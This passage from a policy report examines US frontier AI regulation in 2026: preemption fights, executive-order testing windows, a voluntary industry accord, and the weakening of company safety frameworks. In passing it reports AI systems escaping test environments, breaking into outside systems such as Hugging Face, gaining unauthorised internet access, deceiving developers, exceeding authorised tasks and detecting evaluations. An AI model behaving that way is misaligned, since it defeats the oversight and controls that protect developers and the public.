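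OpenAI and Anthropic differ more clearly on state law. OpenAI's wording, "the same frontier safety risks", could displace a state liability rule for AI catastrophes, since such a rule arguably regulates those risks. Khan expects years of litigation over that phrase unless Congress defines it. Anthropic would preserve state claims and have courts resolve doubts in favour of the states. It told Congress not to preempt anything without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (2026)). It also wants preemption to be "surgical", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

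On liability, OpenAI rejects only a "blanket" safe harbour, so its position would allow a narrower one. A developer might escape some claims by showing that it had complied with the federal rules. Anthropic's terms would rule out such a defence. The difference could decide whether a lawsuit was worth bringing for someone injured by a model.

The July bill gave each company some of what it had proposed. Section 9(b) preempted less than OpenAI's wording would have, and was close to Anthropic's idea of preempting only what Congress takes over. But the bill's 10²⁶ threshold was ten times Anthropic's, and Anthropic's condition for preemption was a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal. OpenAI would have had to accept emergency orders that its blueprint did not provide for.

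### Which ideas reached the bills

OpenAI's central proposal, a mandatory CAISI test before release, does not appear in the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act. The bill's emergency orders are closer to Anthropic's proposal, which was published first, but that timing is weak evidence of influence. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Either the advocates or a run of alarming incidents could have persuaded the sponsors to add an emergency power.

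The June draft already included licensed private verifiers, or independent verification organisations, six days before Anthropic published its framework. The idea resembles Dean Ball's scheme for private regulators, which drew on a paper that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark helped write. Clark therefore had some part in the idea, but several other people were involved in its development between that paper and the bill.

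Shared wording can also mislead. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act define one type of critical safety incident in nearly identical terms, as a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, because both follow SB 53. A reader who compared only those two documents might conclude that Anthropic had drafted the clause.

The state laws are probably the more important channel for developers' influence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. OpenAI's reverse federalism would base the federal law on those state laws. Congress would then adopt the concessions that developers had won in the states, as New York did when it copied California. Congress can also add provisions of its own, as the verifiers and emergency orders show.

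### A gap between the old rules and the new

Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that Congress could preempt state laws before the federal replacement works. Preemption can take effect the day a president signs a bill, while a working system of federal tests takes years to build. The blueprint calls for preemption only once the federal framework is "in place", but a framework can be in place legally long before CAISI has the staff and methods to run it. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and few auditors are qualified. She cites as a precedent a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still lacked a settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

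The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. Section 9 contains no delay, but large developers would not need a federal safety framework or an audit until a year after enactment. If Congress had passed that text in January 2027, and courts had read "new" as the sponsors intended, California could have lost the power to enforce its framework requirement a year before the federal one began. Developers would presumably have kept their frameworks, but they could have weakened them during that year without breaking any law.

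Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties start. Floor preemption should also work, since a state law that applies now protects people more than a federal duty that does not yet apply. Writing that into the bill would be safer than leaving it to a court.

### The industry's case against a patchwork

The usual argument for preemption is that companies cannot reasonably follow fifty different sets of AI rules. CCIA, the trade association that opposed Connecticut's SB 5, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

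About $561 billion of that sum, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects if businesses adopt AI faster, rather than money the government would stop spending. The estimate therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and CCIA chose both assumptions itself. If state laws slow adoption only half as much as Wagener assumes, and revenue changes in proportion, the total drops to about $320 billion. A full accounting would also subtract the value of any harm the state laws prevent.

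The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, but the FRONTIER Act would displace only a handful of them. Those laws apply to a few very large companies and place no duties on a hospital or bank that uses a model, so little of the $600 billion should be credited to the bill.

The patchwork argument is stronger for laws on hiring, health care or chatbots, where a small company may face different duties in each state. On frontier safety, the three states share a template, and a developer can meet both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one by reporting within 72 hours. Filing similar documents with three states still wastes some effort, and the waste would grow if ten more states added their own definitions and audit rules. Common forms and shared audit standards would remove much of it without full preemption. In its own blueprint, OpenAI asks for audits that several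 jurisdictions can accept.

### OpenAI's "speed limits"

On November 1, two days before the midterm elections, OpenAI told Axios that it would soon campaign for mandatory safeguards on the most powerful AI systems. Chris Lehane called the safeguards "speed limits" and said people should always remain in control of the technology. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a plan to press Congress harder, starting in the weeks before new members take their seats in January. The company expected a less friendly Washington and also hoped to influence the 2028 presidential candidates.

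Lehane did not tell Axios what the limits would apply to. They might cap the computing power used in training, restrict how much AI research a company may delegate to AI, or require a pause between testing a model and releasing it. These limits would affect OpenAI and its competitors very differently. A cap on training compute, for example, would favour the company that uses compute most efficiently, while a compulsory pause would most disadvantage the company that releases models most often.

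OpenAI's blueprint had already argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, but it proposed that CAISI mainly measure that pace and inform policymakers. A mandatory limit would also need someone with the power to stop a developer that exceeded it, and in June OpenAI did not want CAISI to be able to block a release.

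## Voluntary agreements between developers and the White House

With no federal law on frontier AI to enforce, the White House has obtained promises from developers three times: a list of commitments in 2023, a testing framework in August 2026 and an accord in September 2026. None carries a legal penalty of its own.

### Why companies volunteer

A company may make a voluntary promise because it already planned to do what it promises, or because it fears a law that would demand more. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled the second motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, the public must spend time and money organising before it can obtain a law. Companies move first, and can volunteer just enough that organising is no longer worthwhile.

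Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 30, leaving the public a net gain of 20. If companies volunteer a measure worth 21, the law would add only 29, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public has no reason to campaign. It ends up with 21 instead of 20, and the companies avoid the stricter law. If the campaign cost 45, a measure worth 6 would be enough. Companies can therefore offer less when it is harder for people to organise.

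Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea on toxic chemical releases in US states in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Releases fell faster where conservation groups had more members, as the theory predicts, although these groups may also have pressured companies in other ways.

In this model, both sides gain only because the companies cannot reverse the measure. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep it, but a promise to test AI models is easier to drop once a bill has failed, and outsiders may not notice. Developers do seem to have a motive to volunteer. According to PPC Land, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expected American labs to join the 2026 testing scheme, if only to forestall more invasive regulation.

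### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

The American chemical industry adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required its members to follow codes on pollution and safety, but in the early years the programme had no outside inspectors and the association did not punish members that ignored the codes.

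Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the programme with other chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies. They found no evidence that joining made a company improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger adjusted for the kinds of company that joined and found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Members could benefit from the programme's reputation whether or not they did what it required.

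The nuclear industry did better. Electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO sent teams to inspect each plant, graded it, and let the utilities' chief executives see one another's grades. A poor grade could also raise a plant's insurance costs. INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, before regulators found operators asleep on duty there in 1987. INPO then sharply criticised the utility's top management, and the chairman and president soon left.

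INPO also had the backing of a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant and did so at Peach Bottom. A utility that ignored its peers therefore risked a shutdown. Most utilities had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes.

An accident at one AI lab would probably bring new rules for the others too, so developers have a similar reason to police the worst performer. But they compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival would learn trade secrets. No American agency has a standing legal power to stop an unsafe model comparable to the nuclear regulator's power to stop a reactor. Responsible Care is therefore the closer precedent, unless developers or the government add real penalties.

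### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They agreed, among other things, to have experts attack their models in search of flaws before release, to protect the models' weights from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

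In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues broke the eight promises into specific items and scored each of the 16 companies on what it had publicly shown it was doing. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

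A zero could mean that a company broke its promise or only that it said nothing. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against thieves in detail, so the scores on weight security are especially hard to interpret. The 16 also included firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are not frontier developers and may have had less to report. Unlike King and Lenox, Wang and her colleagues had no comparison group of non-members, so it is impossible to tell from their scores whether OpenAI did these things because it had promised to. The study does show that the public could not check many of the promises two years later.

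Biden made part of the arrangement compulsory in October 2023, when he ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Some testing continued under separate agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not require anyone to publish the results. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026.

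### How the review window fell from 90 days to 30

The Trump administration became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations a model called Mythos Preview, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials. On May 20, Axios reported that a planned executive order would ask labs to share such models with the government at least 90 days before public release. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the full draft, which says "up to 90 days", making 90 days the maximum rather than the minimum.

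Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day, saying he disliked parts of the order and did not want to slow the United States in its race with China. *Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026) gives Politico's account, in which a senior official said David Sacks had warned that voluntary reviews might become mandatory. Sacks is a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar who still advises the president. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), also citing Politico, names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as opponents too, but reports that OpenAI supported the draft. Gizmodo mentions a more mundane explanation, that the chief executives Trump wanted beside him could not all attend.

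Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its testing provisions, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differ very little from those in the draft.

| | Draft of May 2026 | Order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
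| Mandatory licensing of new models | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |
| Process for testing cyber capabilities | Classified | Classified |
| Who decides which models the scheme covers | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Director of the NSA |

A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day window (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The same source credited him with keeping the framework voluntary and limiting it to advanced models, and said that he and another adviser had pushed for the clause against licensing. Those last three provisions were already in the May draft. Sacks may have won them earlier or defended them against officials who wanted a mandatory scheme, but the only important change between the two texts was the 60 days.

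EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that the longer window would slow product releases. The Western Journal's *Trump Signs Modified AI Executive Order Behind Closed Doors* reports that companies had wanted a 14-day limit. If that is right, Trump settled between the two positions, much as Peltzman's theory of regulation would predict.

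This is fairly good evidence of influence, because the objections came before the change and the change matches them. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers as a group, because OpenAI reportedly backed the longer window, and the most effective opponent was an investor. The order also did not give CAISI the central testing role that OpenAI's blueprint proposed. It gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role, and the NSA decides which models to cover.

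Contrary to many news reports, the 30-day window runs up to the date when a developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If public release comes weeks later, the government has longer to raise concerns before most people can use the model. But because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could give the government a week and still follow the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that a short review might miss some risks.

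Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter window "the AI industry's latest victory". The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?* quotes Politico calling the same order "a sea change" in Washington's willingness to tighten oversight. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the administration asked less of developers in the order than in the May draft, but more than it had when it took office.

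### The framework that developers helped to edit

The order told officials to design the testing framework "with AI developers", so the companies did not have to lobby to be included. Talks were under way by early July, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). Later that month, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026). Data Privacy + Security Insider reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director sent them the draft and that they returned their edits jointly.

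On August 4, officials showed the finished framework to a larger group, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to Fortune (2026). That morning, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not yet seen the details. This seems to conflict with the reports of their edits, but the companies may have seen only a draft. Axios later reported, consistent with this explanation, that industry sent back "red lines" on a draft and the White House then presented the final document. The White House didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies that helped edit the framework are now largely working from memory.

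The edits are still private, but the framework's reported contents hint at them. Axios reports that during the government's review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If she is right, a lab could lose much of its access to its best model for up to a month. Developers rely heavily on their newest models for research, so they are unlikely to have asked for this restriction.

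Other parts are easier on the developers. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The government learns more about what the public will get from testing a nearly finished model, but this leaves less time to fix problems, and the company may already have used the model internally for months. The final text also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release. That gap looked serious by September, after an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

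The order classifies the process for measuring a model's hacking ability. The threshold for inclusion is also classified, Axios reports, and the government shares it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers cannot rewrite the threshold, and the NSA can presumably change it without public notice. But the threshold may not constrain developers much in practice. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were building a new frontier model.

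A developer can decline to take part, but recent events may have made declining look risky. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Officials separately asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask what legal authority it had for such orders and how a company could contest one. An agency that may act against a model without warning gives developers a strong reason to cooperate. The nuclear regulator gave utilities a similar reason, although they knew which rules could get a plant shut down.

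### The accord of September 29

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The midterm elections were five weeks away. By Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's reasoning, companies had good reason to make voluntary commitments because the public was becoming easier to organise.

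On September 29, Greg Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
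2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Banks and other large companies use a similar structure to manage financial risk. It gives an engineer who finds a fault someone to report it to outside the team that wants to release the model. Directors who have received a written warning will also find it harder to claim later that they knew nothing.

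The structure does not specify how safe a model must be. The company chooses its own controls and the auditor checks whether they work, so a developer with modest safety aims could pass an audit more easily than one with ambitious aims. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would also judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Press accounts of the one-page accord mention no level of risk at which a company must stop training or hold back a model, no test of an auditor's independence and no duty to publish what the auditor finds.

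The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they may fill many of these gaps themselves. INPO's members also wrote demanding standards for themselves, but INPO could embarrass a chief executive in front of his peers and affect his company's insurance. The accord gives nobody comparable power over a signatory. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

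The agreement to hire outside auditors by December 31 is the most concrete follow-up so far. The public can check whether each company has hired one, but it will be harder to learn whether the auditor saw the most capable internal models or whether the company changed anything in response to the audit.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as evidence that companies were already accepting responsibility for safety. A legislator could use the accord's clause on future laws to argue that the six companies have already accepted outside audits in principle, which would make audits awkward for them to oppose, while a company could use the same clause to argue that a law should go no further than the four layers.

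Personal ties to the president do not explain who signed. Brockman and Amodei signed the same terms, although Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump, and many of Trump's supporters distrust Amodei.

### Speed, secrecy and the companies left out

The administration completed the testing framework in 60 days. To issue a regulation, a federal agency usually has to publish a proposal, collect comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year. In that time, developers would have released several new generations of models. A voluntary scheme also lets officials learn what works before they write permanent rules.

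There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If the NSA published its questions, a developer could train a model to pass them, or to score just below the threshold. A detailed list of dangerous hacking skills would also help attackers. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems holding sensitive information about models could become targets, which is a reason to let few people see that information.

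None of this explains why the White House withheld the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but that is not a security reason. The White House could have published the framework and kept the benchmarking process secret, just as tax authorities publish the tax code but not their methods for choosing whom to audit.

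More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the document. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, which argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Adam Thierer of R Street, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work, where people can see and question it.

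Smaller labs have a more practical complaint. A company that was not at the briefing does not know how to submit a model, what the government will do with it or which partners may see it early. Some small companies did attend on August 4, but the three companies that edited the draft had at least a week's start on everyone else. Those three also know what they asked for and can compare it with the result.

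Because the framework excludes open models, the companies that make them avoid a month's delay, which is useful to a company trying to catch up. But Nolan reports that some of these companies fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. This seems plausible for banks and hospitals, which like to show that someone has checked what they buy. The disadvantage would be smaller if officials did not tell customers which models they had reviewed, but the framework's rules on that are also secret.

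Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Chinese developers release many of the strongest open models and would probably not submit them to the NSA. American developers of open models might, if the framework let them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials discussed open models on August 4 with Nvidia staff present, less than two weeks after Huang, who champions such models, met the president. The timing shows that Nvidia had access, but the administration had supported open models well before Huang's meeting.

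Publishing the procedure would address most of these objections with little harm to security. Officials could say who may submit a model, how long a review takes, how they choose trusted partners and what happens when a model fails, while keeping the tests and the threshold classified.

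## Company safety policies and the laws that enforce them

The White House accord left each company to choose its own safety controls. State laws on frontier AI do much the same, except that the state can fine a company for breaking its own policy. But the company can usually rewrite the policy first. How much these laws constrain a developer therefore depends on what it has promised and what it would lose by changing that promise.

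### How a safety framework works

A safety framework sets out which safeguards a company will apply if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. One capability threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A company can test for this by comparing how well novices plan such work with and without the model. For models past the threshold, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous answers, controls on who may bypass the filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft.

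At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that rivals' models already pose, the board and the Trust must approve it too. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders may decide without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a board committee can review the leaders' decisions and the board can reverse them. Neither framework requires approval from anyone outside the company.

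The rules work only if the company can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like." The executives who decide whether to release a model may therefore also have to interpret ambiguous evidence about its capabilities.

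### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, writing for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them with safeguards, and governing the process. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than optional ones ("we may consider").

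| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best clause on every criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

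A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most of the companies could therefore promise much more just by adopting clauses that others already use. The gap is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators have long used independent risk officers and internal auditors. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

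The scores measure what companies have written, and their conduct may be better or worse. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The standard is also deliberately demanding for a young industry. The scoring involves judgement, and other raters have put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026.

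### How the promises changed

Several of the largest developers have loosened important promises since 2025.

| Revision | Earlier promise | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model rated above "medium" risk after safeguards | Release of higher-risk models with sufficient safeguards, which OpenAI may adjust if a rival releases a risky model without comparable ones |
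| xAI, August 2025 | Outside experts would test the safeguards | The company "may" give outside experts unredacted documents |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The safety case "will be updated" through further testing and new threat models | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for speeding up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
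| Anthropic, February 2026 | A pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place | Industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it lacked adequate safeguards before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

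In the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It also promises a delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to do so in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Such a race is arguably when a pause would matter most to the public and hurt the company most.

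Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. A November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, with more than 1,000 signatures, also criticised the change. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen," which means it withdrew the promise before competition forced it to choose. Anthropic may still be right that a lone pause would achieve little. The revision also added public risk reports every three to six months and a plan for outside reviews of them, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length. But its board could remove the policy's central promise without anyone else's consent.

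OpenAI's 2025 clause rests on similar reasoning, that the company's own safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has released a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to confirm what the rival has done, announce any adjustment to its safeguards, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy at the time contained a comparable clause.

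Stelling and colleagues argue that such clauses could let companies weaken their safeguards step by step. Suppose two companies have safeguards of strength 9 and 8, and a third releases a risky model with safeguards of strength 4. The first two could fall to 5 and still be more protective than the third. If the third then fell to 3, they could fall to 4. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should stop this, but each step looks small and each company judges its own steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed standards could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

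Google presented its September 2025 revision as a stronger policy because it added harmful manipulation to the list of risks and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments. But the wording became looser. The earlier version named three councils that would oversee decisions, while the revision refers only to an "appropriate governance function." Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although they acknowledge that public wording can become vaguer while internal practice improves.

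Smaller revisions can also remove an inconvenient obligation. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, saying that the old schedule encouraged rushed work. In May 2025, it removed the requirement that its next security standard protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic had a plausible reason for each change, but it did not have to convince anyone outside the company.

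### When companies applied their own rules

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both acted on standards they had written themselves, at some cost.

Axios reported that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from rewards. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, and a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

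OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. No law set those standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

Several things probably led OpenAI to follow these rules. The evidence was hard to explain away, since one model had got online and another had done badly in tests. OpenAI was also under investigation by California's attorney general, and a further accident would have strengthened the case for stricter laws. The delays were also short enough for OpenAI to tolerate. The September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Mowshowitz quotes its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, which describes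 more signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. This makes good results on those tests less reassuring. The episodes are evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of weeks, but they don't show whether it would accept one that let a rival take its customers.

Anthropic's decision concerned AI that speeds up AI research. One way its models can cross the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly results from automation. A doubling means two years' progress in one, so if capabilities normally grew as though effective computing power rose ninefold a year, they would have to grow as though it rose 81-fold (9 × 9). A rise in researchers' productivity is not enough by itself. In July 2026, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not apply if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been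 much slower without AI.

On November 5, the independent evaluator METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected rather than what it had observed. If the threshold had not included the word "expect", the company could have waited for more data. The risk of a lawsuit probably mattered too, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that misleads them about a material fact in such a filing.

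The policy did not require Anthropic to stop. Once the threshold is crossed, at least one outside reviewer must examine any risk report that Anthropic publishes with significant redactions, and the commitments to delay can apply if the competitive conditions are met. Anthropic also plans to log and monitor all its critical AI development and to pursue much stronger security. Under the policy that this one replaced in February, a similar threshold called for security good enough to stop state-level thieves, and Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not provide the required safeguards. The rule made Anthropic disclose something important, but the February revision had already removed much of what the disclosure would once have triggered.

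### Why legislators let companies write the rules

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the standard argument for this kind of law in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A government can tell a factory which filter to install, or set a limit on pollution and let the factory choose how to meet it. Management-based regulation instead requires the company to study its own risks, write a plan and, in many cases, follow it. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this works best where companies differ too much for one method to suit them all and where the government cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI fits both conditions, because methods change every few months and the worst harms have not happened.

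Some evidence suggests that planning helps. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied American states that made factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. The requirement reduced reported releases by roughly 30%, but the effect faded after about six years. Factories could often save money by wasting fewer chemicals, so their interests partly matched the public's. But an AI developer that delays a model for safety may simply lose sales. Coglianese and Lazer warned that laws requiring companies to plan need closer government oversight where private and public interests diverge.

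In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a form of oversight they called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules, and a regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. An independent group inside the company monitors compliance and must tell the regulator if managers overrule it. The state punishes breaches of the approved rules. To guard against regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public interest groups to see what the regulator saw and take part in negotiations.

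California and New York adopted only part of this design. Companies write the rules and the state can punish breaches, but no official has to approve the rules.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

The two laws take a large developer through nearly the same steps, set out in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026):

1. Publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security, incident response and internal use. California asks how the developer "approaches" each subject. New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.
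2. Follow the framework, and review it at least once a year.
3. With each new frontier model, publish a report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
4. Send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state must agree to it.
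5. Report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger.
6. Pay a penalty for breaking the framework, failing to publish or report, or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance. Only the attorney general can sue, and a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

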